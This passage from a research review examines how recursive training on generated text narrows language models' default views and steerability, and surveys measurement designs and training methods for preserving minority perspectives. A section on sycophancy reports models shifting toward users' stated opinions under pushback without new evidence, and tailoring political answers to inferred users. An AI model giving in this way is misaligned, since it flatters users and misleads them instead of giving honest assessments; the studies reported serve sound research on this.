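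Keisha and colleagues suggest that recursive training disrupts how the model handles the examples. Prompt length is another possible cause, because the training text came in 64-token blocks and a prompt with several examples is much longer. The difference could also be due to chance, which can easily move a score on 100 questions by 5 percentage points. If the difference is real, steering by example might fail before steering by instruction.

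The subject of the training text had a clearer effect. On questions about world religions, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points per generation with general Wikipedia text and by about 0.05 with passages related to religion. A model might likewise remember the arguments about the town centre for longer if its training text kept discussing local traffic, though nobody appears to have tested this with opinions.

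An average score can also hide losses in particular skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write new exercises, used a stronger model to supply checked answers, and added both to the existing training data. Each generation started from the same base model.

Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the accumulated data improved some of the mathematical skills it was already good at, such as handling data and money, but worsened skills it had not fully mastered, such as algebra and scheduling. In a separate comparison of three models, ordinary self-written exercises raised the average score by no more than half a point, but gains and losses in individual skills could have offset each other in that average.

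Requests for an unpopular perspective may resemble a weak skill, because the model has seen fewer good examples of them. If so, recursive training could improve a model's answers to common requests while worsening its answers to rare ones. This is only an analogy, since it is easier to identify a wrong answer in algebra than to tell whether a model has answered faithfully as a shopkeeper.

### Prompt conditions compared

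| Experiment | Prompt in the test | What the researchers recorded | Default output or steerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodel and West | Held-out Wikipedia text | Prediction error | Neither |
| Zhang | Fixed passages | Prediction error and entropy | Neither |
| *Break Step* | Openings of Wikipedia paragraphs | Repeated phrases | Form of the default, not its views |
| Srivastava | Passages from books | Frequencies of words | Form of the default, not its views |
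| *SIGMA* | The same passages in every generation | Spread of meanings | Form of the default, not its views |
| Guo and colleagues | Openings of passages | Sentence structure | Form of the default, not its views |
| Wang and colleagues | Blocks of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles | Political slant | Mostly default, with some influence from the article |
| Roe and colleagues | Requests for advice | Strength of one trait | Default |
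| Proskurina and colleagues | Biographies with two professions, exam questions | Gender gap, accuracy | Neither |
| Keisha and colleagues | Exam questions in several formats | Accuracy | Neither, but a related ability |
| Luo and colleagues | Mathematical and scientific problems | Accuracy, mastery of skills | Neither, but a related ability |

Only Wang et al. and Roe et al. recorded anything like the views in a model's answers. Their results differ, possibly because they used different models, prompts, traits and sampling methods. The experiments support the claim that recursive training can make a model's views converge, particularly when training continues from the previous weights, when selection keeps pushing in one direction, or when the software always picks the most likely text. They don't support the claim that it generally does, even for default output.

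In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues attribute the fragmented evidence to a lack of standard tools, inconsistent evaluation and varying measures of collapse. They are developing shared software for recursive training experiments. Model size also limits the evidence, since most of the models tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The evidence on steerability is indirect. A model that can only guess on MMLU probably can't argue a shopkeeper's case well either, so Proskurina and colleagues' worst result suggests that continued training on generated text can destroy steerability along with other abilities, at least in a very small model. Their restarted models kept most of their general knowledge, which is consistent with the idea that the base model's weights preserve what it learned from human text.

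But good general knowledge doesn't guarantee steerability, because a model may know the shopkeepers' arguments and still not voice them when asked. Exam scores alone would not have shown the losses that Dierking and colleagues found after one round of training.

We can't infer from a model's narrower default output whether it has also lost steerability. None of the experiments in the table tested whether later generations could still express a view when prompted for it, after they had stopped mentioning it by default.

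The necessary methods already exist for single models. For example, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares an unsteered model with the same model under persona prompts and with versions fine-tuned on text from demographic groups, including men and women, liberals and conservatives, and people from several parts of the world. The comparison covers one generation, so it can't show whether the persona prompts would have the same effect after repeated training on the model's own answers.

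## How to measure both losses across generations

An experiment that followed both properties over several generations would need few new tools. A researcher would train a chain of models on generated text, save a checkpoint from each generation, and put the same contested questions to every checkpoint under five conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | The question alone | Distance between its answers and the population's |
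| Named perspective | The question and an instruction to argue for view B | Share of answers that support view B |
| Persona | The question and a description of a shopkeeper | Distance between its answers and real shopkeepers' |
| Examples | The question, after an opponent's answers to other traffic questions | Share of answers that support view B |
| Recognition | Two answers and an instruction to pick the one that expresses view B | Accuracy |

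The named perspective, the persona and the examples need separate scores, because a model may respond to one kind of request and not to another.

As in the tests by Dierking and colleagues, the researcher should request both views and describe each in the same words in the recognition and steering prompts. Otherwise, a clearer description in one prompt could explain a difference between the two scores.

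Some test questions should resemble those in the training text, and others should cover topics that the text does not. Otherwise a change that affects only familiar questions could look like a general one.

### Multiple choice and free text

Every question should appear in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, because some models that no longer pick the opposing answer from a list can still write an argument for it. In the multiple-choice form, the researcher can read the probabilities directly, average them over both orders of the options, and check that the answer letters still receive most of the probability.

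Measuring how much free-text answers vary in meaning requires labeling them first. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the meaning a model chooses from how it words that meaning. They had a language model label each generated story on eight attributes, such as location and genre, and then measured how varied the labels were. For the town's question, the labels could be the side an answer takes, its main reason, and whether it develops that reason or only mentions it.

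The number of answers has to be the same in every generation, because larger samples contain more distinct views. Srivastava found 43% fewer distinct words in the last generation of GPT-2 than in the first when using the longest text samples of equal length, but 24% fewer when using 13,000 words from each.

### Chains and controls

The researcher would run the test on several kinds of chain. In some, each generation restarts from the base model, and in others, it continues training from the previous generation's weights. The models could write the training text at a temperature of 1.0, at 0.8, or under a set of persona prompts. Two weight regimes, three sampling methods and five random seeds make 30 chains, or 150 training runs over five generations. That is feasible with small models, since Srivastava's main experiment took 900 such runs.

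The sampling settings in the test must stay the same, however the training text was produced. Srivastava measured every model at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. With this top-p, the software samples each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. That suits a study of vocabulary but not one of rare views. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 98% and "no" 2%, "yes" alone reaches the threshold and "no" never appears. A test for minority views should therefore sample from the full distribution, with fresh random numbers for every request.

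The most important control is a chain trained on human-written text with the same starting weights, format and number of steps, because further training may weaken a model's response to instructions whatever the text contains. If, for example, the share of answers supporting a requested view falls by 80 percentage points in the recursive chain and by 20 in the control, only about 60 points of the drop are attributable to the generated text.

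Researchers should also test each checkpoint's general ability, for example by having it predict unseen human text or answer exam questions. If a model can no longer write a coherent paragraph about anything, its failure to defend a minority view is weak evidence that it has lost minority views in particular.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher tests two chains on 100 yes/no questions like the town's. On every question, 30% of the population and 90% of the group that the persona describes hold view B. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of answers that express view B, and the last gives the percentage of questions on which the model recognises both views.

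Chain 1:

| Generation | Neutral | Named view | Persona | Seven examples | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 30 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 30 | 95 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 89 | 94 | 97 |
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 55 | 48 | 96 |
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 93 |

Chain 2:

| Generation | Neutral | Named view | Persona | Seven examples | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 30 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
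| 0 | 30 | 95 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 90 | 94 | 97 |
| 3 | 2 | 95 | 89 | 93 | 97 |
| 5 | 1 | 94 | 89 | 91 | 96 |

The default output narrows in the first generation of both chains. In chain 1, steering still works at that point but has mostly failed by generation 5, whereas in chain 2 it never fails.

A benchmark of the default alone would give the same total variation distances from the population (0, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.29) for both chains. It would also be misleading about when the damage occurs, because nearly all of the change in distance comes in generation 1, before steering has worsened in either chain. Between generations 1 and 5, the distance grows by only 0.03, while the share of requests for view B that chain 1 follows falls from 95% to 12%.

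Recognition in chain 1 stays above 90%, so most of its steering failures are "won't" failures, unlike those Dierking and colleagues found on cultural-value questions.

The mixture formula predicts the slight decline under seven examples in chain 2 if the default narrows and the components stay intact. This assumes, as before, that each example triples the odds of the opponent's view and that an opponent says no 95% of the time. With three examples, the same formula predicts that the share of "no" answers falls from 88% in generation 0 to 21% in generation 5. A researcher who tried only three examples might conclude that chain 2 had lost the view, so the test should use at least two different numbers of examples.

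### How many answers to collect

A view that a model expresses in 2% of its answers has a 0.98ⁿ chance of being absent from n independent answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the researcher needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

or about 150 answers per question. A 1% view takes about 300 and a 0.1% view about 3,000. If 150 answers don't contain the view, its share is probably below 2%, but it needn't be zero.

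The more checkpoints a researcher tests, the more likely it is that at least one sample will miss a view by chance. If a view appears in 2% of the outputs from each of 20 checkpoints, and the researcher samples 150 outputs from each, there is a 63% chance that at least one sample omits it. The researcher should draw a second sample before concluding that a view has vanished.

Labelling errors can make a view seem to be still present after it has disappeared. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of answers as expressing the view, 78% of 150-answer samples will seem to contain it. A rare view produces few positive labels, so a person can check them all.

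Detecting the decline of a rare view in the default output takes far more answers than detecting a large fall in steerability. To have an 80% chance of detecting a view's fall from 2% to 1% of default answers, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 2,300 answers from each generation. Detecting a fall in steerability from 95% to 70% takes fewer than 40. Steering tests therefore add relatively few answers to an evaluation that already samples the default output thoroughly.

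Collecting more answers can't make up for running too few chains. Drift can remove a view from most chains without changing its average share, so the researcher should report both the average and the number of chains that lost the view. Five chains are enough to reveal a common failure but can't rule out an occasional one. If none of the five loses the view, the risk of loss could still be as high as 45%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% would take 59 chains without a loss.

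### Asking for the missing answers

Suppose that none of 150 answers from generation 5 mentions ambulances. In a recovery test, we change the request without naming the missing argument and check whether the model can still produce it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose one such request. They prompt the model for several answers, usually five, instead of one, and for the probability of each. The prompt can also specify answers from the tails, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

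The method follows from their explanation of why post-training narrows output. They argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more typical more helpful. Suppose a reward model learns this preference with strength α, and training penalises movement away from the base model with strength λ. Among answers of equal merit, the ideal trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

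p₀(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/λ

where p₀ is the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. With γ = 2, a 70/30 split becomes about 84/16, and a 2% view falls to 0.04%.

Sharpening toward typical replies leads a model to answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke. The same sharpening leads it to answer a request for a distribution of jokes with a varied list, because that is the most typical reply to such a request. Asking for a distribution may therefore bring back variety that is lost when asking for one joke.

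In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. Zhang and colleagues also had the Tulu 3 checkpoints write poems and measured how much the poems differed in meaning. After DPO, direct prompting retained 23.8% of the base model's diversity, and verbalized sampling retained 66.8%. They also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct prompting mostly returned a few states, such as California and Texas.

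In verbalized sampling, asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. When people rated pairs of jokes for variety on a scale from 1 to 4, direct prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for several jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities seemed to help more there. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities.

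Asking for variety may also bring back only part of what a model can produce. Springer and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on story writing. Asking the tuned models for several different stories in one conversation made their stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models' stories. If a recovery prompt elicits the ambulance argument, the model can still produce it, but a failure is inconclusive because a better prompt might work.

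### A million poems

Another way to look for hidden variety is to collect a very large amount of output. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 open-weight models write 1,130,888 poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 30.7% and 49.8% of each model's rhymes. The figure was 11.9% in a collection of 1,442 human poems, but the comparison is rough because that collection is small and has a different mix of poems.

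Yet each model also rhymed thousands of different words. The totals, which include only rhymes within two lines of each other, ranged from 3,794 words for the smallest Qwen3 model to 6,929 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy" rather than incapable, because they can write varied poems but usually don't.

Each model wrote roughly one poem for each of 70,680 prompts, which differs from drawing 150 answers to one question. Much of the variety may have come from the range of forms and topics in the requests. The study therefore shows what the models can produce across many requests, which is closer to steering by topic than to the default output for a single prompt.

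Both studies tested released models that still had most of what they had learned from human text, not recursively trained models, so their results don't show how much variety would remain after five generations of training on generated text. Variety in poems also doesn't show that a model can represent a minority's opinions accurately. A model that can rhyme 7,000 words may be unable to explain why some residents oppose the closure, and a list of five views may misstate all of them.

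A recovery test for the chains would therefore need two further steps. The first is to ask every checkpoint for a neutral list, such as US states. If generation 5 can't produce that either, it has probably lost the ability to write lists, and its failure on the town's question is weak evidence that it has lost opinions. The second is to ask the model for a full argument for each view it lists, and have people who hold that view rate the argument.

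A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, unlike further training such as recognition tuning. So if the model produces the ambulance argument when the prompt doesn't contain it, the argument must have come from the weights.

### Forecasting a loss before it happens

Since an occasional loss takes dozens of chains to measure, a method that predicts it from fewer runs would be valuable. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* offers one. It splits the problem into two parts, which we can translate to the weekend closure:

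1. If a model mentions weekends in a given share of its answers, probability theory gives the exact chance that the next training set will contain 0, 1, 2 or more such answers.
2. To find out what a model does with them, the researcher trains separate models for one generation on sets with different numbers of weekend answers, and records how often each model mentions weekends afterwards.

Together, these give a table P of the chances of moving from one count to another in a single round. If μ is the distribution of counts at the start and h(k) is the chance that a model trained on k weekend answers counts as a failure, the risk after G rounds is

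R = μ · Pᴳ · h

The researcher can calculate R for many mixtures of human and generated text without running a full chain for each. The name "single-generation" is slightly inaccurate, because the method also uses short pilot chains to learn what the training sets in later rounds look like.

The paper tested the method on ten kinds of generator that produce points on a plane. Each round used 128 training examples, some real and some from the previous model. The method forecast the chance that, after six rounds, a model would produce the most typical examples of a rare type less than half as often as it should. For nine generators, the average error was 2.60 to 5.69 percentage points. For the tenth, an image-generation method called DDIM, it was 16.38 points, because the generator's output drifted from round to round in a way that single-generation runs didn't capture.

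The method also worked on small pictures of clothes, in which bags were the rare type. In one setting, the forecast risk of failure was 34.6%, and 35.4% of 192 real chains failed. This experiment shows how a simple count can mislead. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, about the same share as at the start, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its starting value. If a judge only checks whether an answer mentions ambulances, the measured share could likewise stay steady while the developed argument disappears.

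The paper doesn't test language models. Its formula also holds only if a model responds to a given training set the same way in every round. That is plausible when each generation restarts from the same base model. When training continues from the previous weights, the response may change as the weights change, much as DDIM's did. The researcher would then have to run the full chains, and steerability also seems most at risk in these chains.

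## Which of the two to train for, and how

Measuring both losses doesn't tell a developer which one to prevent. One position is that only steerability matters. An assistant may have a single default view on the town centre, as long as it argues the other side when someone asks. The argument needs three premises:

1. People who want another view will ask for it.
2. The model will then express that view faithfully.
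3. Default answers don't reduce what later models can say.

This argument is convincing for the vegan who wants a recipe, because she knows what to ask for and can see whether she got it. Each premise needs testing when the question is contested.

### Whether people ask

An opponent of the closure who wants a leaflet will ask for one, but a resident who hasn't made up her mind may not notice that the assistant's answers favour one side.

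Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) studied people in that position in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. *Science Advances* published their two preregistered experiments in March 2026. The 2,582 participants wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant suggested continuations that the researchers had biased towards one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warnings before or after the writing did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

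People who don't notice a slant have no reason to ask for an alternative, so many of the people whom a narrow default affects most won't ask for one. But the researchers chose the bias in these experiments, so the results show what a slanted assistant can do without measuring how slanted ordinary assistants are.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) provides some evidence on ordinary assistants. It put 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election to six models in neutral wording. A model had a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses fell into one category. GPT had a clear tendency on 84 issues, and on 77 of those the tendency was to be neutral or ambivalent. Grok had a clear tendency on 59 issues and supported the proposition on 50 of them. DeepSeek had one on 49 and supported the proposition on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposition, which may partly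 reflect how the propositions were worded and chosen.

A default can therefore be narrow in different ways. Unlike an assistant that always supports the proposal, one that always gives the same balanced answer at least tells an undecided resident that there is another view to ask about.

### Whether the answer is faithful, and what later models learn

The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, some models kept most of their steerability after their default output had collapsed, while others lost almost all of it on multiple-choice questions. Other models follow a request but give a caricature. A developer therefore has to test each model for faithfulness.

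The premise about later models depends partly on how many people request a view instead of using the default. The hypothetical model 2 answers yes 99% of the time by default and no 95% of the time when someone requests view B. Suppose every resident posts one of its answers online, and a later model learns from them. If all the opponents, who are 30% of residents, request view B and everyone else uses the default, about 29% of the posted answers oppose the closure. If only 5% of residents request view B, fewer than 6% of the answers oppose it.

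A narrow default does little damage to the stock of text that later models train on if everyone who holds a minority view asks the model to express it, but a lot if few do. It is unknown whether that damage makes the next model less steerable, because the published experiments on recursive training haven't tested this.

### The case against matching a population

If a narrow default is risky, an alternative is to make the default match the spread of answers in the population. For the town's question, the model would answer yes to 70% of the people who ask and no to 30%.

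Someone then has to choose the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* treats how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success as separate questions. The town's residents may favour the closure while people in the surrounding villages, who drive in to shop, oppose it. Both groups have a stake, and survey data can't settle how much each should count.

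Even an undisputed statistic can be a questionable target. Women make up 21% of software developers in the United States, according to the figures used in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026). A model that writes stories could match that figure or make half of its fictional developers women. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues argue that the choice has to depend on the application, because accurate statistics are essential for some uses and reinforce existing inequities in others.

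Matching also does little for the individual user, because only someone who collects many answers can see the match. Two neighbours who ask the same question may get opposite recommendations, and neither learns that the other answer exists.

Some questions also call for one reliable answer. For example, the rules either still allow ambulances into the closed centre or they don't. If residents asked about this, a model that matched public belief would misinform them as often as the public is wrong.

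*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) instead sets a separate standard of neutrality for each type of prompt. When a user explicitly asks for one side of an argument, a model is neutral if it argues that side faithfully, and refusing is a failure of neutrality. Questions about what someone should do require a balanced presentation. The paper doesn't claim that these are the only or the best definitions. For the town's question, these standards would require steerability when someone asks for a leaflet and something close to Overton pluralism when someone asks for advice. Neither standard requires the model to match the residents' 70/30 split.

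Matching is still the right aim when the purpose is to imitate a population, for example to test a survey before paying to run it. The prompt can usually specify the population, so this becomes a steering task.

### When steering turns into agreement

The objection that *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* raises against Overton pluralism also applies to steerability. A model that adapts readily to what users want may tell them what they already believe.

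Suppose that every supporter in the town who mentions her opinion hears that the closure is a good idea, and every opponent hears that it is a mistake. The answers split 70/30, as the residents do, but nobody has heard a view she didn't already hold.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* includes a small test of how models respond when users push back. In each conversation, the user makes a contested claim, the model replies, and the user then insists or expresses displeasure without new evidence. The test covered 198 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Three annotators judged whether the model's second reply moved towards the user's view and, if the model revised its position, whether it gave a new reason.

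| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second reply moves towards the user | 73% | 81% |
| Revisions based on new evidence or argument | 18% | 11% |
| Revisions that simply give in | 49% | 62% |

The paper calls these results illustrative. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, the pressure was a stress test rather than a sample of ordinary behaviour, and newer models have replaced both of those tested. The coding rules required annotators to count ambiguous revisions as giving in, which would tend to make the figure for giving in too high, although the paper describes it as a lower bound.

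Users can get this effect without insisting. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Replacing one contested term with another, without changing the substance of the question, reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of paired questions for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Answers also moved towards the user's position when the user stated a political ideology.

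*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that a model may infer something about the user even from a standard test prompt. A model that seems progressive in an audit can give recognisably conservative answers when it infers that the user is conservative. The default output distribution is still well defined for a fixed prompt, but it may be a poor guide to the answers people with different opinions receive.

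Steerability is still desirable. If a user writes "Write the case against the closure," a good assistant would argue that side. But a user who writes "I own a shop and I think the closure is a mistake, am I right?" is asking for an assessment, and a good assistant would give the same one it would give a supporter of the closure. Both this assistant and one that agrees with everybody would pass a steering test that contains only explicit requests, so a developer also needs prompts in which the user states an opinion but doesn't ask the model to adopt it.

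Training a model to take no stance isn't a general solution. It keeps the model from flattering users, but also from doing tasks that require taking a side, such as writing a persuasive leaflet. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a no-stance model as a comparison, but only for two of its four datasets. In the other two, the user explicitly asks for a verdict, so a response without one fails the task.

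### Training on the shares of each answer

The simplest way to change the default is to train on survey results. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives each question one correct answer, so the ideal model puts all its probability on that answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, instead uses the whole distribution of human answers as the target:

loss = −Σ P(y | x) · log Q(y | x)

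P is the share of people who gave answer y, Q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all questions and answers. The loss is smallest when Q equals P, so if people split 70/30 on a question, training moves the model's probabilities towards 70/30.

Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on Pew questions. On questions outside the training set, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Part of the original error was overconfidence, since choosing a single better temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17 without any training. But changing the temperature can't correct a model that ranks the answers in the wrong order.

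Open-ended answers were harder. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", which 100 people had answered. The average total variation distance on new questions fell by 0.07, but only to 0.67. The model trained on these short answers also lost its creative abilities, and Jo describes such side effects as unpredictable. Whether training on one political topic improved results on another depended on how closely the two were related.

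### Stance-distribution matching

Developers also want an assistant to be helpful, so they need to control its mix of views without giving up the reward that makes it so. Dierking and colleagues add a term to the usual RLHF objective. The model maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p₀) − (1/η) · KL(v ‖ q)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, p₀. The third penalizes the difference between v, the mix of views in the model's answers, and q, a target mix that the developer chooses. A smaller η makes this third penalty stronger.

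The ideal solution, as noted earlier, changes only how often each view appears. For a single prompt, Dierking and colleagues show that the share of view s is proportional to

v_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = β/(β + η)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce 99% yes and the target is 70%. If η equals β, α is 0.5 and the result is 94% yes. If η is one ninth of β, α is 0.9 and the result is 77% yes.

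The extra term also limits the effect of a strong reward. Suppose that the base model and the target are both 70% "yes" and 30% "no", and that every "yes" answer earns 0.1 more reward than every "no". Under ordinary RLHF, the share of "no" falls towards zero as β grows. With η fixed at 5, it never falls below about 21%. With η at 50, which makes the penalty weaker, it can fall to 0.3%, so the penalty must be strong to guarantee that a view keeps a meaningful share.

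The extra term can't restore a lost argument within a view, though. If ordinary RLHF has removed the argument about ambulances from the answers against the closure, raising the share of "no" to 30% produces more answers about shops and none about ambulances. To protect the ambulance argument, the developer would have to list it as a separate view in the target.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses two language-model judges. One identifies the prompts that involve the chosen dimension, such as individual choice versus the good of the group. The other rates each of several sampled answers on a scale between the two sides. Training then penalises the difference between the target mix of ratings and the actual mix, pooled across all the relevant prompts.

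Dierking and colleagues pool the prompts because estimating a mix for each one would take many samples. They also consider the pooled target more natural, since a target for each prompt would require the model to change its stance when someone repeats a question. But pooling weakens the protection for any particular view. A model could meet a 70/30 target by always taking one side on 70% of the questions and always the other on the rest, so nobody who asked about closing the town centre would by default hear the case against it.

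The test so far is preliminary and covers two settings with a version of Llama 3 8B. In each, the reward favoured one side of one cultural value, while the target specified a mix for another. The model's default output concentrated on the rewarded side, and the mix on the other value moved closer to its target. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability and propose combining it with recognition tuning in future work.

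### A token that chooses the view

Jiang and colleagues separate the choice of an attribute from the writing of the response. They add a steering token for each attribute, such as "male" and "female". When someone asks for a response about a nurse, the model first draws a token and then writes a response that follows from it.

The two steps use different losses. A KL term fits the token probabilities to the target distribution. The other term uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of from pairwise comparisons. Here it rewards text that agrees with its token and penalises text that doesn't.

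The team tested the method on gender, race and sentiment for 39 occupations, using real statistics and even splits as targets. The table gives the average error across the six settings. For two attributes, this error equals the total variation distance.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Target percentages stated in the prompt | 0.311 | 0.250 |
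| Supervised fine-tuning on data with the target mix | 0.135 | 0.131 |
| DPO | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| Steering tokens | 0.085 | 0.116 |

DPO did worse than no training. When the target was an even split between men and women, every model trained with DPO had an error of 0.5, which means it produced the same gender every time. Stating the percentages in the prompt didn't help either, probably because a model writes each response without access to the others.

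The success carried over only partly to longer text. When the models wrote stories about a day in the life of someone in each occupation, steering tokens controlled sentiment better on average than the other methods, but not gender. For Llama 3.1 8B with an even target for US occupations, the gender error was 0.38 without training and 0.37 with the tokens. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. This is a serious limitation because a view on the town centre also has to last for several paragraphs.

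The design closely resembles the mixture formula, with the token probabilities as mixing weights and the responses after each token as components. In principle, a user who wanted view B could select its token directly instead of leaving it to chance, so the same training would serve both default output and steerability. Jiang and colleagues found that the frequency of male responses closely followed the probability of the male token. But they didn't test contested opinions, or whether ordinary requests for a perspective still worked after training.

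### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' method, trains a model to work out from the prompt which distribution of answers to produce. Each training sequence describes a task and then gives many examples from the same source. For a survey, the description might introduce a respondent, each input is a question, and each output is that person's answer. Other sequences contain poems in one form or draws from a random number generator.

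Only the outputs count towards the loss, not the description or the questions. Before the first output, the model has seen no examples, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits the description. With each further output, it can adjust its predictions to the person or process that produced the data. The examples are in random order, and 20% of sequences omit the description. In those sequences, the first output doesn't count towards the loss. Training starts from a base model. It lasts only one epoch because repeated passes could make the probabilities overconfident.

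Sorensen and colleagues tested the tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on data sources not used in training. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models had lower log loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy rose in only 3 comparisons, fell in 2 and stayed about the same in 10. On free text, the tuned models matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in 4 and did worse in 1.

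On the World Values Survey, the typical probability Gemma assigned to a person's real answer was 26% after Spectrum Tuning, 22% for the base model, and under 2% after ordinary instruction tuning. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding the damage done by ordinary instruction tuning, and the gain over the base model is smaller.

Sorensen and colleagues also report that the method often covers more of the valid outputs and improves the match to target distributions on new datasets. They believe it is the first method to improve that match beyond the base model's.

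The comparison with instruction-tuned models isn't quite like for like, because Spectrum Tuning uses no ordinary chat data and replaces the roles of user and assistant with description, input and output. A developer would still have to turn the result into an assistant without undoing the gains. The skill it teaches may also need limits in an assistant. Predicting a shopkeeper's next answer from her earlier ones is useful for simulating a survey, but an assistant that did this when she asked for advice would tell her what she already thinks.

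### A better match with fewer differences between groups

Training a model on human survey data doesn't necessarily make it more responsive to different people. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then gave the models personas that combined a nationality with details such as age, sex and education, and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents.

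The alignment and diversity scores use the same measure of similarity, which gives partial credit for an answer close to the right one on a scale. Alignment is the similarity between the model's answers and those of the matching people. Diversity is the average difference between the model's answers for personas from different countries.

Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity started between 17.5 and 31.2 and fell below 11 in every model. In Qwen2.5, it fell from 31.2 to 5.1. Diversity among real people was 37.9.

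The models had moved towards majority answers, choosing the most common human answer more often than people do. The number of different options they used per question fell from more than 2 to close to 1, while people used 3.6. A version of Qwen3 trained without the US and Australian data mostly gave an answer about attending religious services that only 6% of people had chosen.

Part of the trade-off comes from how the alignment score is calculated. In the earlier example, 60% of shopkeepers say "definitely not". If we compare single answers with those of randomly chosen shopkeepers, a model that always says "definitely not" gets an average similarity of 0.82, while a model that gives each answer as often as the shopkeepers do gets 0.76. Always giving the most common answer therefore scores higher, unless the persona reveals which shopkeeper is answering.

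That doesn't explain everything, because the best single answer should still differ between countries that disagree. Zhang and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that fine-tuning compresses cultural differences into a small part of the network's activations, but their analysis doesn't establish that this causes the collapse.

Spectrum Tuning and *Aligned but Flattened* both use answers from the World Values Survey. Spectrum Tuning shows the model many answers from one person and tests the probability it gives to the next one, which penalises a model for ruling out minority answers. *Aligned but Flattened* describes each person by a few demographic traits and scores single answers. Models trained on survey data can therefore show more or less sensitivity to individuals, depending on what the training sequence contains and how the test scores the model.

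### Whether any method improves both

None of these methods has been shown to improve both the default answers to neutral prompts and the response to explicit requests for a view. Recognition tuning restored steerability but left the default mostly unchanged. Stance-distribution matching and steering tokens changed the mix of unprompted answers, but neither was tested afterwards on requests for a perspective. Spectrum Tuning comes closest, since it improved both steering by example and the match to target distributions. But its prompts normally describe the target distribution, so the match is itself a kind of steering.

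None of these teams repeated their training over several generations on generated text, either. Falahati and colleagues' result on curators with different preferences covers many generations, but only for default output, not steerability.

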